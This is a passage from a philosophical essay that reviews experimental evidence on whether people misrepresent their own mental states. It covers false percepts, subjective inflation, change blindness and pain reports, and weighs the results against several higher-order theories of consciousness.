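Lau and Rosenthal suggested that future experiments could test whether researchers can predict what an experience is like from prefrontal activity alone, from early sensory activity alone, or only from both together. Healthy volunteers suit this better than patients because researchers can compare false percepts with real ones in the same person. A *false alarm*, a report of a stimulus that was not there, might come from a stray sensory signal or from a mistake at a later stage, and only the second kind could be an empty case.

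Ress and Heeger (2003), in *Neuronal correlates of perception in early visual cortex*, asked people to detect a slight increase in the contrast of a pattern while measuring activity in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. These areas were more active when people wrongly reported an increase than when they missed a real one. Early visual activity therefore matched what people reported more closely than what was on the screen. But greater overall activity doesn't show what that activity represented, and some of the false reports may have been guesses.

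Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Expectation cues and false percepts generate stimulus-specific activity in distinct layers of the early visual cortex* (2023). They scanned 25 people who were judging which way a faint striped pattern, or *grating*, was tilted. On some trials, the screen showed only visual noise. Participants also rated their confidence, so the researchers could identify trials on which participants were confident they had seen a grating that was not there.

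The scanner could distinguish layers of the cortex. Signals from earlier stages arrive mainly in the middle layers, while signals from later stages arrive mainly in the deep and superficial ones. When participants confidently saw a grating in pure noise, activity in the middle layers of V2 reflected the tilt they reported. A sound before each trial had hinted at the likely tilt. Activity in the deep and superficial layers reflected this expected tilt, but the expectation did not affect what participants reported seeing.

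Visual cortex therefore carried the specific content of these false percepts, and the signal seems to have come from earlier visual processing. If a participant had the higher-order thought "I am seeing a left-tilted grating", the thought was probably true of her visual state. The result also fits the appearance view, since Rosenthal expects sensory states to cause higher-order thoughts in most cases. But it removes a reason to think that confident false alarms are empty.

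However, this result is an average over many trials, so on some of them the participant may have been confident even though her visual cortex represented no grating. To find such trials, researchers would have to read the grating's tilt reliably from a single moment of brain activity, which is much harder than finding an average difference.

### Hallucinations produced by conditioning

Learning can also lead people to report things that are not there. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) repeatedly showed people a checkerboard while playing a tone. They adjusted the tone for each person so that it was sometimes easy to hear and sometimes very difficult. As the experiment went on, they showed the checkerboard without the tone more and more often. Participants pressed a button to say whether they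 had heard the tone, holding it down longer the more confident they were.

Many people reported hearing tones on trials that had none. People who heard voices in daily life reported these absent tones more often than people who did not, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. The researchers modeled perception as a combination of input from the ears and learned expectations. Voice-hearers seemed to give more weight to their expectations.

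The conditioned hallucinations would be empty cases if the expectation produced the thought "I am hearing a tone" without involving the auditory system. But auditory cortex was active during them, along with the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lie outside the sensory areas. The expectation may have produced a first-order auditory state, which the participants then represented correctly.

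The evidence here is less specific than in the study of gratings. The experiment used only one tone, so the researchers couldn't check whether auditory activity matched one reported sound and not another. Activity in auditory cortex might also reflect careful listening. A version with two tones of different pitch, each paired with its own picture, would be more informative. It would reveal a mismatch if someone confidently reported the high tone while her auditory cortex represented the low one.

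### Imagery mistaken for perception

In a 1910 experiment, Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana while looking at a screen, and secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. The participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images. Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming, Peter Kok and colleagues have since studied the opposite mistake, in which people take something they are imagining for something they see.

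In *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021), Dijkstra and colleagues had people imagine gratings while trying to detect barely visible real ones. In three experiments, people were more likely to report a real grating when they were imagining the same one. Expectation did not explain the effect, but the researchers could not tell from behaviour alone whether imagery had added to the sensory signal or only changed people's decisions about what to report.

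Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, gave each participant only one critical trial, because people who discover that real patterns sometimes appear start to look for them. Their results supported a model in which real and imagined signals combine, and people judge that something is real when the combined signal crosses a threshold. On this model, a very vivid mental image could seem real even with nothing on the screen.

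In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues looked for this process in the brain. They scanned 26 people who were trying to detect a faint grating that appeared in noise on half the trials. At the same time, the participants imagined either that grating or a different one, and rated how vivid the image was. When they vividly imagined the grating they were trying to detect, they were more likely to say it was there, even when it was not.

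Activity in part of the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected the strength of the signal, whether real or imagined. People were more likely to mistake imagery for perception on trials when activity there was stronger. Activity in the anterior insula, towards the front of the brain, correlated with whether people judged the grating to be real.

This fits *perceptual reality monitoring*, the idea that a higher-order process classifies sensory activity as a sign of something in the world, as imagination or as noise. Lau develops a theory of consciousness of this kind and presents his position as a "centrist manifesto", according to *Hakwan Lau, In Consciousness We Trust* in BJPS Review of Books. As in joint determination, the sensory activity supplies the details of what the person sees.

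This process can go wrong even when a first-order state is present. Suppose a man imagines a left-tilted grating so vividly that he says he saw one. His visual system represents the grating, so he is right about its tilt. But if seeing and imagining are different kinds of first-order state, his thought "I am seeing a grating" is false and doesn't match his first-order state. He reports that the grating looked real, as the appearance view would predict. Wilberg could say that the man's state is conscious with respect to the tilt, which his thought represents accurately, but not as a case of seeing. It is hard to know what such an experience would be like. Gennaro could call it a partial match, but his view would then again be hard to distinguish from Rosenthal's.

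However, if real and imagined signals combine, nothing in the man's visual state may mark it as imagined. He would then be wrong about where the state came from but not about what it is like, as the blind man who described an exercise book may have been. The experiments so far don't show which description is better.

In the 2025 study, the mistakes occurred with unusually strong visual signals, so they do not seem to have come from a failure of monitoring alone. For an empty case, we would instead want the insula to respond as it does to a real grating while the visual areas represent no grating.

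### When a scan finds nothing

Even if a study found this pattern, the first-order state might still exist. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and a single point in a typical scan covers hundreds of thousands of neurons. A small group of them could represent a face without noticeably changing the measured signal. After a stroke, the blood supply may also respond abnormally to neural activity, so a negative scan is especially hard to interpret in the rare Charles Bonnet patients.

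A negative scan is stronger evidence that a sensory state is absent if the scan usually detects such states when they are present. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that a patient's hallucination is an empty case, with no matching sensory state. If the scan detects existing states 80 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, a negative result raises that chance to about 35 per cent. If it detects them only 30 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 13 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but researchers could estimate the real detection rate by showing people faint pictures and checking how often the scan revealed what they saw.

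Lau and Brown also make the empty case easier to establish by counting the first-order state as missing whenever the relevant early sensory activity is missing, even if a later area represents the same content. But location alone doesn't make a state higher-order. If a patient's prefrontal cortex represented "there is a face on the left", this would be a first-order state, while "I am seeing a face on the left" would be a higher-order one. Researchers may be able to tell from brain activity that a state concerns a face, but it is much harder to tell whether the state represents the face or the patient's seeing it. Kirkeby-Hinrup thinks researchers could test for misrepresentation in principle, but that the tests are not yet feasible.

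Comparing false percepts with each other would be more practical. Researchers could choose two sets of trials in which people were equally confident and gave equally detailed descriptions, but visual cortex represented the reported pattern much more strongly in one set. If the descriptions stayed just as specific and consistent as the visual signal approached zero, the appearance view would become more plausible.

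## Seeing more than perceptual processing supports

People often seem to see more at the edges of vision, and in places they are not attending to, than their visual systems can process. Lau and Brown treat this *subjective inflation* as similar to the empty case but less extreme. The person has a first-order visual state, but Lau and Brown think it is too weak to account for how well she says she sees. Researchers can produce and measure inflation in healthy volunteers, whereas hallucinations after brain damage are rare and hard to study.

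### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Researchers first have to separate how well someone can detect something from how willing they are to say they have detected it. Suppose a father is listening to a crackling baby monitor. If he goes upstairs at the slightest sound, he will rarely miss his daughter's crying, but he will make many needless trips. If he waits until he is sure, he will make fewer needless trips but miss more crying, even though his hearing is just as good.

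Signal detection theory describes perception in a similar way. Each time a person looks for a stimulus, her perceptual system produces an internal signal whose strength varies because of random noise, so the signal can be strong even when nothing is there. She answers "yes" when the signal exceeds a threshold called her *criterion*. A yes is a *hit* if the stimulus was present and a false alarm if it was not.

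Her *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average signal with the stimulus and the average signal without it, divided by the signal's spread (its standard deviation). Researchers estimate d′, and her bias c, from her hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If c is zero, her rate of misses equals her rate of false alarms. A positive c means she is cautious, or *conservative*, and a negative c means she is *liberal*.

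### Gratings at attended and unattended places

Dobromir Rahnev, Hakwan Lau and colleagues used these measures in an influential experiment in 2011. An arrow showed participants which diagonal of the screen to attend to. Four patches of visual noise then appeared, one in each quarter of the screen, and some contained a faint grating. A second cue showed which diagonal participants had to answer about, and on 30 per cent of trials this was the unattended one. The researchers gave the unattended gratings more contrast so that d′ was the same with and without attention.

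Participants detected the gratings equally well at attended and unattended places, but they said "yes" more often at the unattended places, whether or not a grating was there. In another version, a grating always appeared, and participants judged which way it tilted and rated how visible the tilt was. They gave higher ratings at the unattended places, though they judged the tilt no better there.

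The extra contrast might have caused these differences, so the researchers also compared gratings of equal contrast. With the faintest gratings, participants were still more willing to say "yes" at unattended places, and they tended to rate the tilt there as more visible. With the strongest gratings, the detection bias disappeared and participants rated the tilt as more visible at attended places. The effect therefore seems limited to stimuli that are hard to see.

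The researchers repeated the detection task with a bonus for the most accurate participants, and then with feedback after every trial as well. The bias remained, which suggests that participants were not simply answering carelessly. It also remained when the patches appeared too briefly for participants to move their eyes to them.

### One criterion for two kinds of signal

Rahnev and colleagues explain the results by supposing that attention makes the signal steadier as well as stronger, and that people apply the same criterion everywhere. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

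| | Attended | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal, no grating | 0 | 0 |
| Average signal, grating | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Spread | 1 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shared criterion | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hits | 62% | 77% |
| False alarms | 12% | 23% |

Sensitivity is equal at the two places because 2.4 divided by 1.6 is 1.5. At the attended place, the criterion is 0.3 standard deviations below the average signal from a grating, so the signal exceeds it for 62 per cent of gratings. At the unattended place, the criterion is 0.75 standard deviations below the average, so the signal exceeds it for 77 per cent. When there is no grating, the signal also exceeds the criterion more often at the unattended place, because its spread is wider. Visibility ratings follow the same pattern if people give a high rating whenever the signal is strong evidence for one tilt, because a wider spread produces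 more extreme signals.

"Inflation" is a slightly misleading name for this. In the example, c is zero at the unattended place and 0.45 at the attended one, so the person is unbiased where she isn't attending and too cautious where she is. We can't tell from a difference between the two places alone which one she misjudges.

A follow-up brain-imaging study gave the explanation some support. When activity in the areas that control attention was low before a stimulus, responses in a motion area varied more from trial to trial. Confidence was also greater, though Lau and Brown report that participants performed no better and that average activity in early visual areas was no higher.

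The shared criterion is more doubtful. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* describes how the idea first gained support through studies of inflation, which then became key evidence for higher-order theories. But Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, points out that models in which people adjust their criterion fit the same results equally well. In 2018, Rachel Denison and colleagues ran an experiment that could distinguish the two kinds of model, and the results conflicted with some predictions of a fixed criterion.

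### Confidence at the edge of vision

Solovey, Graney and Lau looked for the same bias in peripheral vision in *A decisional account of subjective inflation of visual perception at the periphery* (2015). Participants tried to detect stimuli at the centre and the edge of vision. When sensitivity was matched, they said "yes" more often to peripheral stimuli, even with feedback. A later study found a similar bias in a driving simulator, where people judged the colour of pedestrians' clothing in places they were not attending to.

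The evidence about confidence is much less consistent. In 2018, Brian Odegaard and colleagues asked people to judge the tilt of a peripheral grating, either alone or between two others that made it harder to identify. When people answered wrongly, they were more confident if the other gratings were present. In *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026), Beatson, Metzger and Toscani object that this study didn't compare peripheral with central vision.

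Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi made that comparison in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (2021). Participants judged the tilt of one grating at the centre and another 30 degrees away, then said which answer was more likely to be right. They favoured their answer about the central grating even when they were equally accurate at both. Toscani and colleagues suggest that inflation may be confined to unattended places, since participants were attending to both gratings.

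The task matters too. Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, showed 12 people photographs of deserts, beaches, mountains and forests for a twentieth of a second. Sometimes only the centre was visible, and sometimes only the outer part. When the two views allowed equally accurate answers, people were more confident about the outer part, possibly because it covered a larger area. Sharvashidze and colleagues suggest that people trust peripheral vision for the overall layout of a scene and central vision for fine detail.

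Odegaard's group has since tested its own theory on a display extending 40 degrees to either side. According to Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025), a collection of conference abstracts, participants again made more false alarms at unattended places, even after the researchers had told them about the bias. But when the researchers matched performance across the periphery, confidence fell with distance from the centre. In the same session, Luhe Li and Michael Landy reported a study in which participants marked where a brief spot had appeared and set a range around their answer. They set wider ranges further out, where their answers were less accurate. The evidence is therefore stronger for the bias in detection than for the claim that people are generally overconfident about peripheral vision.

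Inattention does not always make people say "yes", either. In inattentional blindness, someone busy with a task fails to report an unexpected object in plain view. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments with more than 25,000 people, in which those who denied noticing the object could still tell something about its features, but were conservative about saying they had seen it. Rahnev's participants may have said "yes" more readily because they were expecting gratings, whereas these people were not expecting the object.

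### Losing colour without noticing

Michael Cohen and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether people notice the loss of colour in their peripheral vision. Science News Explores' *You don’t see as much color as you think* describes how, as students explored a scene, the researchers tracked their eyes and gradually removed the colour from everything except the area around where each student was looking. Most students did not notice when about three quarters of the visual field had lost its colour. According to Beatson and colleagues, some didn't notice even when less than 5 per cent of the display was still in colour.

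These students missed a change, which is not the same as reporting a colour, so the result does not establish that they went on experiencing a fully coloured scene. They may have experienced little peripheral colour to begin with, or they may have experienced the grey and failed to compare it with what was there before.

Abid notes that ordinary peripheral vision discriminates colours about as well as central vision if researchers allow for the smaller area of cortex that processes it. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Aizawa and colleagues (2023) add in *Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?* that not everyone accepts that weaker colour processing implies a different experience. In the virtual scene, though, the outer region contained no colour, so any colour the students experienced there must have come from their brains.

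### A richer experience or a biased answer

Abid distinguishes two meanings of "inflation". In *visual* inflation, the unattended grating looks more vivid. In *cognitive* inflation, the person only believes more readily that a grating is there. Abid argues that the experiments don't show which occurs, because both would produce more "yes" answers and higher ratings.

Resistance to feedback seems to favour visual inflation, since knowing about a visual illusion doesn't make it go away. Abid answers that beliefs can be stubborn too, as when a superstitious person keeps knocking on wood. Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020), in *Defending subjective inflation*, doubt that biases like superstition would affect simple judgements about gratings. They think we should accept reports of visibility and confidence as evidence about experience unless we have a specific reason not to.

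That is a sensible default, but there are specific reasons for caution here. The same person can give different impressions of her experience depending on the question. When people compare an attended stimulus with an unattended one, the attended one usually looks stronger. *Different Attentional Regimes Maintain Global Visual Coherence* (Okubo, Nishida and Miyoshi, 2026) shows that a single model can produce both this effect and inflation. Comparisons depend mostly on the average signals, which attention raises, while yes-or-no answers also depend on how often a signal is extreme. More "yes" answers therefore need not mean that unattended gratings typically look more vivid.

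Ratings can also reflect something other than the feature a researcher is studying. In *Visibility Is Not Performance*, people rated displays as about equally clear even when more items or a more difficult feature made the task harder. They may have been rating how clearly they saw the whole display, and those ratings could have been accurate.

### Filling-in and generic experience

Alternatively, the visual system may supply the missing detail. Otten and colleagues describe an example in *The Uniformity Illusion* (2017). Participants stared at the centre of a display whose outer elements differed from the central ones. After a while, the outer elements seemed to change to match. This happened with shape, orientation, motion and several other features. If sensory cortex represents the uniform pattern, the person's first-order state is as rich as her experience, and her higher-order thought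 can be accurate.

One result could suggest a mismatch instead. Looking at tilted lines for a long time changes how the next line looks. After the uniformity illusion, this change depended on the tilt actually shown on the screen, not the tilt participants had seemed to see, so early visual areas had apparently kept representing the real tilt. But Beatson and colleagues take this as evidence that the illusion arises at later stages of vision, and a later visual area could hold a first-order state of the uniform pattern. With colour and size, the illusion does leave an after-effect that lasts several seconds.

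Filling-in plausibly explains why a large textured wall looks textured all over. It explains Rahnev's results less easily, because the gratings appeared for only about a third of a second and the classic illusion takes several seconds to develop. The two processes may also occur together. In dim light, the centre of the eye has a blind spot that the brain fills in from the surroundings. In another Vision Sciences Society abstract, Hui Men and Alexander Schütz found that people trusted this filled-in content more than what they really saw further out.

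Knotts and colleagues propose that inflation feels different from filling-in. When a board hides the middle of a horse, we sense that the middle is there but don't see its colour or texture. They think inflated peripheral vision is similar, in that we feel that visual features are present without experiencing extra detail. This is close to the unspecific experience that joint determination predicts, and Rosenthal also allows for experiences of colour without an exact shade. But a coarse experience could equally come from a coarse visual state that the higher-order thought represents correctly. The only mistake would then be believing that the experience is detailed.

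### Whether a misplaced criterion misrepresents anything

A criterion is a rule for turning signals into answers. It can be badly chosen, but by itself it doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false. Inflation is a case of higher-order misrepresentation only if the person also has a false representation of her own seeing.

False alarms don't establish that people see more than their perceptual processing supports. With the numbers in the table, the average signal is about 2.1 on both unattended false alarms and attended hits. If a strong enough signal amounts to a visual state of a grating, the person is right about her own visual state in both cases.

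But she might be wrong about how reliable her visual state is. Suppose gratings appear on half the trials. A signal of 2.1 then makes it 88 per cent likely that there is a grating at the attended place, but only 70 per cent likely at the unattended one. If she represents the two signals as equally trustworthy, she misrepresents at least one of her visual states. Beatson and colleagues describe a model by Winter and Peters (2022) in which this kind of mistake about noise causes peripheral inflation.

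This would be a mismatch case, but using the same criterion in both places does not show that she makes the mistake. She might register that one signal is noisier and still be unable to apply two criteria at once. Li and Landy's participants seem to have known quite well how unreliable their peripheral vision was. Even if she overestimates a signal's reliability, it does not follow that the grating looks more vivid to her.

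Knotts and colleagues defend inflation by arguing that criterion shifts can be perceptual. They cite experiments in which changing the excitability of V1 made "yes" answers more common without changing sensitivity. These results support the idea that inflation affects experience, but they also suggest that the first-order state has changed, which leaves less for a mistaken higher-order state to explain.

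### What the no-consciousness reply has to claim

Nobody thinks Rahnev's participants experienced nothing at the unattended places. *An embarrassment of richnesses* observes that even when someone reports a grating that isn't there, defenders of inflation usually hold that she has an illusory experience of one. If every overestimate of a visual state abolished the experience, and inflation were as common as its defenders think, much of the visual field would normally be missing from experience. This would be a serious problem for a version of the no-consciousness reply on which any error eliminates the state.

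Wilberg's version does not have this consequence. He can say that a participant consciously sees a striped patch, because her thought is right about that, but that her experience lacks the extra clarity she attributes to it. On this view, her visibility rating is too high. This is Abid's cognitive inflation, and the experiments so far are compatible with it.

But Wilberg still has to say how clear the experience is. If it is only as clear as the visual state allows, the visual state determines clarity even when the thought represents a different degree of it. He would then be treating clarity differently from colour, since he holds that a mistaken thought about colour leaves the person with no conscious experience of either colour. If the experience has no particular degree of clarity, it is as hard to imagine as an apple seen in no particular colour.

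Gennaro may not need to deny inflation. On his conditions, an experience can match a higher-order thought that is more specific than the first-order state. If a participant's visual state represents only a roughly tilted patch and her thought represents a sharply tilted grating, she should experience a sharply tilted grating, as the appearance view also implies. Kriegel does not require accuracy, so he can allow the experience too, though his theory does not determine how clear it would be.

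Of these philosophers, only Wilberg seems to need to reject what participants say. He has to claim less here than about hallucinations, because it is easier to believe that someone has overrated a faint grating on a four-point scale than that she is mistaken when she says she is seeing a face.

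## Change blindness, dental fear and other apparent mismatches

Rosenthal thinks that healthy people often misrepresent their own mental states. His examples include changes that people fail to see, dental patients who report pain from a numbed tooth, pain that seems worse when someone inflicts it on purpose, and colours glimpsed in a crowd. In each case, he thinks, the first-order state exists but the person's awareness of it is inaccurate. To show this, we need evidence, independent of the person's reports about her experience, of what the first-order state represents, and evidence that her experience differs from it. We also have to rule out that whatever altered her experience altered the first-order state too, because her higher-order thought would then be accurate.

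### Changes that people miss

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change to a scene, typically during a blink, an eye movement or a brief blank. In 1996, John Grimes published an experiment in which he altered photographs as people moved their eyes. Simons and Ambinder report in *Change Blindness* that half of the observers did not notice when two people in a photograph exchanged heads. Odegaard, Lee and colleagues add in *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades* that Grimes's participants missed changes to things they had looked at both before and after the change.

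Suppose a woman looking at a photograph doesn't notice when a man's hat in it changes from red to blue. On Rosenthal's reading, she is still aware of herself as seeing a red hat, although her visual system now registers a blue one. Weisberg and Rosenthal call this a dramatic case of misrepresentation.

But she could miss the change without misrepresenting anything. She might experience the hat as red and then as blue, but never compare the two. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that first-order theorists explain change blindness this way, as a failure to retain the old image or compare it with the new one. Rosenthal's reading therefore requires that her visual system has registered the blue while she is still aware of red.

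### What the visual system registers

For the first of these claims, Weisberg and Rosenthal cite *Change Detection Without Awareness* (Fernandez-Duque and Thornton, 2000). Participants saw 16 small rectangles, half upright and half on their sides, for a quarter of a second. After an equally short blank, the rectangles reappeared with one turned by 90 degrees. Participants then saw only that rectangle and the one diagonally opposite, chose which had changed, and said whether they had been aware of a change.

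When participants said they had not been aware of a change, they still chose correctly 57 per cent of the time if they had been told to say "aware" only when they had seen the rectangle change, and 55 per cent of the time if the instructions were more lenient. A later experiment arranged the rectangles in a ring, and accuracy without awareness rose to 58 per cent with 12 rectangles and 63 per cent with eight.

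Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these effects are small. If people either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 57 per cent means that they knew it on about 14 per cent of these trials, and a score of 63 per cent means about 26 per cent. They may also have worked out the answer from what had *not* changed. Suppose a participant can attend to a of the n rectangles, and is sure that these stayed the same. If one of them is the unchanged rectangle in the final pair, she can choose the other by elimination. If not, she guesses. When she has not attended to the rectangle that turned, her expected accuracy is

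P = a/(n − 1) + ½ [1 − a/(n − 1)].

If she attends to two rectangles, this gives 64 per cent for a ring of eight and 59 per cent for a ring of 12, almost exactly matching the experimental results. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton point out that the fit depends heavily on the numbers assumed. But if people did it this way, their visual systems need not have registered the change at all.

The effect is also fragile. In *Implicit Detection of Change*, Norvilas and Miller (2010) tested 48 students with a ring of eight rectangles. Half the students did the original task, and when they were unaware of the change they chose correctly only 51 per cent of the time. The other half did a version in which a sixth of the trials contained no change. They scored 54 per cent, which was above chance overall but not in the first half of the session. Norvilas and Miller think a conscious strategy explains such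 results better than unconscious detection does.

Laloyaux, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2006) provide somewhat better evidence. They corrected for several biases that critics had identified in earlier experiments of this kind, and still found that an unnoticed change in one item's orientation influenced people's decisions about the orientation of a later item. Their result concerns the changed feature itself, not only its location. Brain recordings in *Event-related potentials reveal rapid registration of features of infrequent changes* also suggest that the brain registers the features of changes that people miss.

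It would be surprising if the visual system never registered a new feature that stayed in plain view. But detecting a change also requires some information about how things were before, so if these participants did detect changes unconsciously, they probably registered the new orientation and kept a trace of the old one. Nobody asked them which way the rectangle had seemed to be facing, so the experiments don't show that anyone's experience differed from her visual state.

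### What people are aware of after a missed change

Isaac Lee, Addison Sans and colleagues, including Rosenthal, did ask about awareness when they repeated Grimes's experiment in *Change detection and saccades* (2025). Odegaard and colleagues had described an early stage of the project, in which 42 people in Florida and Hong Kong looked at 100 images. In half of the images, one object changed during an eye movement. The participants had to remember as many details as they could and report any change they noticed.

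In the 2025 paper, participants missed about half of the changes. When they missed one, they were about equally likely to say they had been aware of the old feature as of the new one. Those who had looked at the object after it changed were more likely to choose the new feature, and those who had not were more likely to choose the old one. This pattern suggests that the even split was not just the result of guessing.

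The people who chose the old feature seem to fit Rosenthal's description. But many of them had not looked at the object since it changed, and the visual system takes in much less detail from objects we aren't looking at directly. Their visual states may have contained little about the new feature, or may still have represented the old one. People who had looked straight at the new feature probably had a visual state that represented it well, and they tended to say they were aware of it. So reports of the old feature were more common where the evidence for a visual state of the new one was weaker.

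The best candidates for a mismatch are people who looked directly at the object after the change and still chose the old feature. But they were asked what they had been aware of, so they had to answer from memory. Someone could see the blue hat as blue and later remember the red one, perhaps because she had looked at that one for longer. Researchers could reduce this problem by interrupting people while they were still looking at the changed object and asking what colour it seemed to be, but the question might make them look again and notice the change.

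### Two features in one visual state

Brinck and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2017), in *Change blindness in higher-order thought*, explain the reports of old features differently. They propose that the first-order state can keep track of both the old and the new content, and that the higher-order thought is about the old content. The woman thinks "I am seeing a red hat", and part of her visual state does represent one. They call this thought "true but not veridical" because it is true of her visual state but leaves out the new content, giving her an outdated picture of the scene. They think such representations are good enough for most purposes, and that the mind aims more at reliability than at tracking every fact.

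Some evidence suggests that people do keep both contents. *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* describes a study by Silverman and Mack of how shapes people had seen affected their later responses. Both the original and the new shape had an effect when participants missed the change, but only the new shape did when they noticed it. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reviews further evidence, including an experiment in which people who missed a change had to pick the old object over an unfamiliar one, and the new object over another unfamiliar one. They got both answers right slightly more often than they could have by remembering only one of the objects.

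Rosenthal could reasonably reply that the trace of the old object is a memory. If the woman is remembering a red hat and seeing a blue one, her thought that she is *seeing* a red hat is false. But she would still be right that she is in a state that represents a red hat. Her mistake would instead be about whether that state is perception or memory, much like the mistake of the people who took imagined gratings for real ones. It is also hard to say when a visual state becomes a memory. A detailed trace remains for a fraction of a second after an image disappears, and many psychologists regard it as partly visual.

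Kirkeby-Hinrup (2018), in *Change Blindness and Misrepresentation*, also gives an interpretation on which no misrepresentation occurs, and rejects three replies on Rosenthal's behalf. He concludes that change blindness should be left out of the debate about misrepresentation until there is further evidence. That seems right about the experiments so far, though some missed changes may still turn out to be mismatches.

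People can also miss slow changes that happen in full view. Frey and colleagues showed people a 20-second video in which a large central area gradually changed colour over 16 seconds. They then covered the area and showed it again in a colour from some stage of the change or, in later experiments, sometimes in a quite different colour. People had to say whether it matched what they had seen just before it was covered. Those who had missed the change seemed to have both a precise, recent memory of the area that was easily disrupted and a longer-lasting memory that was too coarse to distinguish the stages. If the precise memory reflects what they were experiencing, they experienced the current colour all along and did not realise that it had changed. On that interpretation, their higher-order thoughts were accurate throughout.

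### Dental fear

Some dental patients report pain during drilling although the tooth is anaesthetised or no longer has a nerve. According to Rosenthal, the dentist may explain that they are probably feeling vibration and fear. When the drilling resumes, the patients no longer feel it as pain, yet they still remember the earlier sensation as painful. On the appearance view, their first-order states were sensations of vibration and fear the whole time, and the explanation changed only how the patients were aware of those states. Rosenthal admits that the case is exotic and does not want it to be the main example of misrepresentation.

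The evidence that the patient has no pain state comes from the tooth. A missing nerve can't send a signal, but pain depends on the brain, which can produce it without normal input, as when amputees feel pain in a missing hand. So a frightened patient may really be in pain. If the tooth still has a nerve, she may be feeling ordinary pain because the anaesthetic only partly worked.

Rosenthal cites two studies as independent support, but neither was about dental patients. In the first, by Anderson and Pennebaker (1980), students placed a finger on a vibrating emery board. Those who had been led to expect pain tended to rate the sensation as painful, and those who expected pleasure tended to rate it as pleasant. As in dental fear, people described a vibration as pain because of what they expected. But Anderson and Pennebaker had only the ratings, so they couldn't tell whether the expectation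 had changed the sensation itself, the students' awareness of it, or just the words they chose.

In the second study, Koyama and colleagues (2005) also recorded brain activity, this time while applying painful heat to healthy volunteers who had learned to expect a particular intensity. When the volunteers expected less pain than the heat would normally cause, they reported less. Activity also fell in several brain areas that respond to pain, including the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and other bodily sensations. Expectation therefore seems to have changed the first-order state along with the reports. The study didn't test whether fear can create pain from nothing. But if fear affects the brain in a similar way, the dental patient's higher-order thought may be true, and the study supports that possibility more than it supports a mismatch.

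Researchers could compare a patient's brain activity before and after the dentist's explanation, using the same drill on the same tooth. If activity related to pain fell when she stopped reporting pain, the explanation would probably have removed a real pain. If sensory activity stayed the same and she now reported vibration, Rosenthal's account would have much stronger support. But the areas involved in the unpleasantness of pain also respond to many other things, so the researchers would need a pattern of activity that distinguishes pain from fear.

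### Pain inflicted on purpose

Gray and Wegner (2008) gave people electric shocks that seemed to result from another participant's choices. People rated the shocks as more painful when they believed the other person meant to hurt them than when they believed the harm was unintentional. Rosenthal reasons that identical shocks "presumably result in identical pains", so people must be misrepresenting the pain's intensity in at least one condition.

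Most of this argument depends on the claim introduced by "presumably". Gray and Wegner controlled the shocks and collected ratings but did not measure the first-order pain. Koyama's volunteers received identical heat, yet their sensory areas responded differently depending on what they expected. Believing that someone means to hurt you might increase the response to a shock in the same way, for example by making you attend to it more. People would then be right that the pain was worse. An angry participant might also choose a higher number to complain.

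This is probably the weakest evidence for a mismatch among Rosenthal's examples, although it would be one of the easiest to test. Researchers could repeat the experiment in a scanner. If sensory areas responded the same way to the shock in both conditions, the difference in ratings would be harder to attribute to the first-order state.

### Colours at a glance

In Rosenthal's most ordinary example, a person looking at a crowd experiences the shirts only as red or blue, although he thinks her visual states represent their exact shades. If he is right that this is misrepresentation, it happens all the time. Weisberg and Rosenthal similarly suggest that we may represent a dense grove of trees at the edge of vision as a group, without being aware of the trees' individual colours and shapes.

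Rosenthal answers Block's objection to generic experience by distinguishing the visual state from what seeing the shirt is like for the person. Block would presumably deny that the two differ, but Rosenthal replies that Block can't assume this, because it is what they disagree about.

That answer defends the possibility of generic experience, but it also limits what the example can prove. The crowd is a case of misrepresentation only if the visual state is specific and the experience is generic, and someone who shares Block's view will deny that the experience is generic. Block could say that the person briefly experienced every exact shade and lost most of the detail before she could report it. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* calls this kind of explanation *overflow*, because it holds that people consciously experience more than they can think about or report.

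Alternatively, the visual state may be generic. Rosenthal infers that it is specific from the fact that each shirt has an exact shade. But a glance is brief, and most of the crowd falls outside the centre of vision, so the visual system may not register every shade precisely. Researchers could test this by briefly showing people a crowd, then asking them to choose between two similar reds for a particular shirt. If people chose accurately but insisted they had seen the shirt only as red, this would be some evidence that the visual state was specific. Block could still say that the choice revealed a specific experience they were unable to describe.

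Even if Rosenthal is right about both the visual state and the experience, the thought "I am seeing a red shirt" is incomplete rather than false, so the example has little bearing on the no-consciousness reply.

### If Rosenthal is right about the cases

If each example is as Rosenthal describes it, the appearance view implies that people experience what their higher-order thoughts represent. The table shows what Gennaro's and Wilberg's requirements for a match seem to imply in these cases.

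| Example | First-order state | Higher-order thought | Gennaro | Wilberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed change | seeing a blue hat | "I am seeing a red hat" | no experience of the hat's colour | sees a hat consciously, but not as red or blue |
| Dental fear | vibration and fear | "I am in pain" | no experience of pain | no conscious pain |
| Intended pain | moderate pain | "I am in severe pain" | severe pain, if the concepts partly match | conscious pain of no particular severity |
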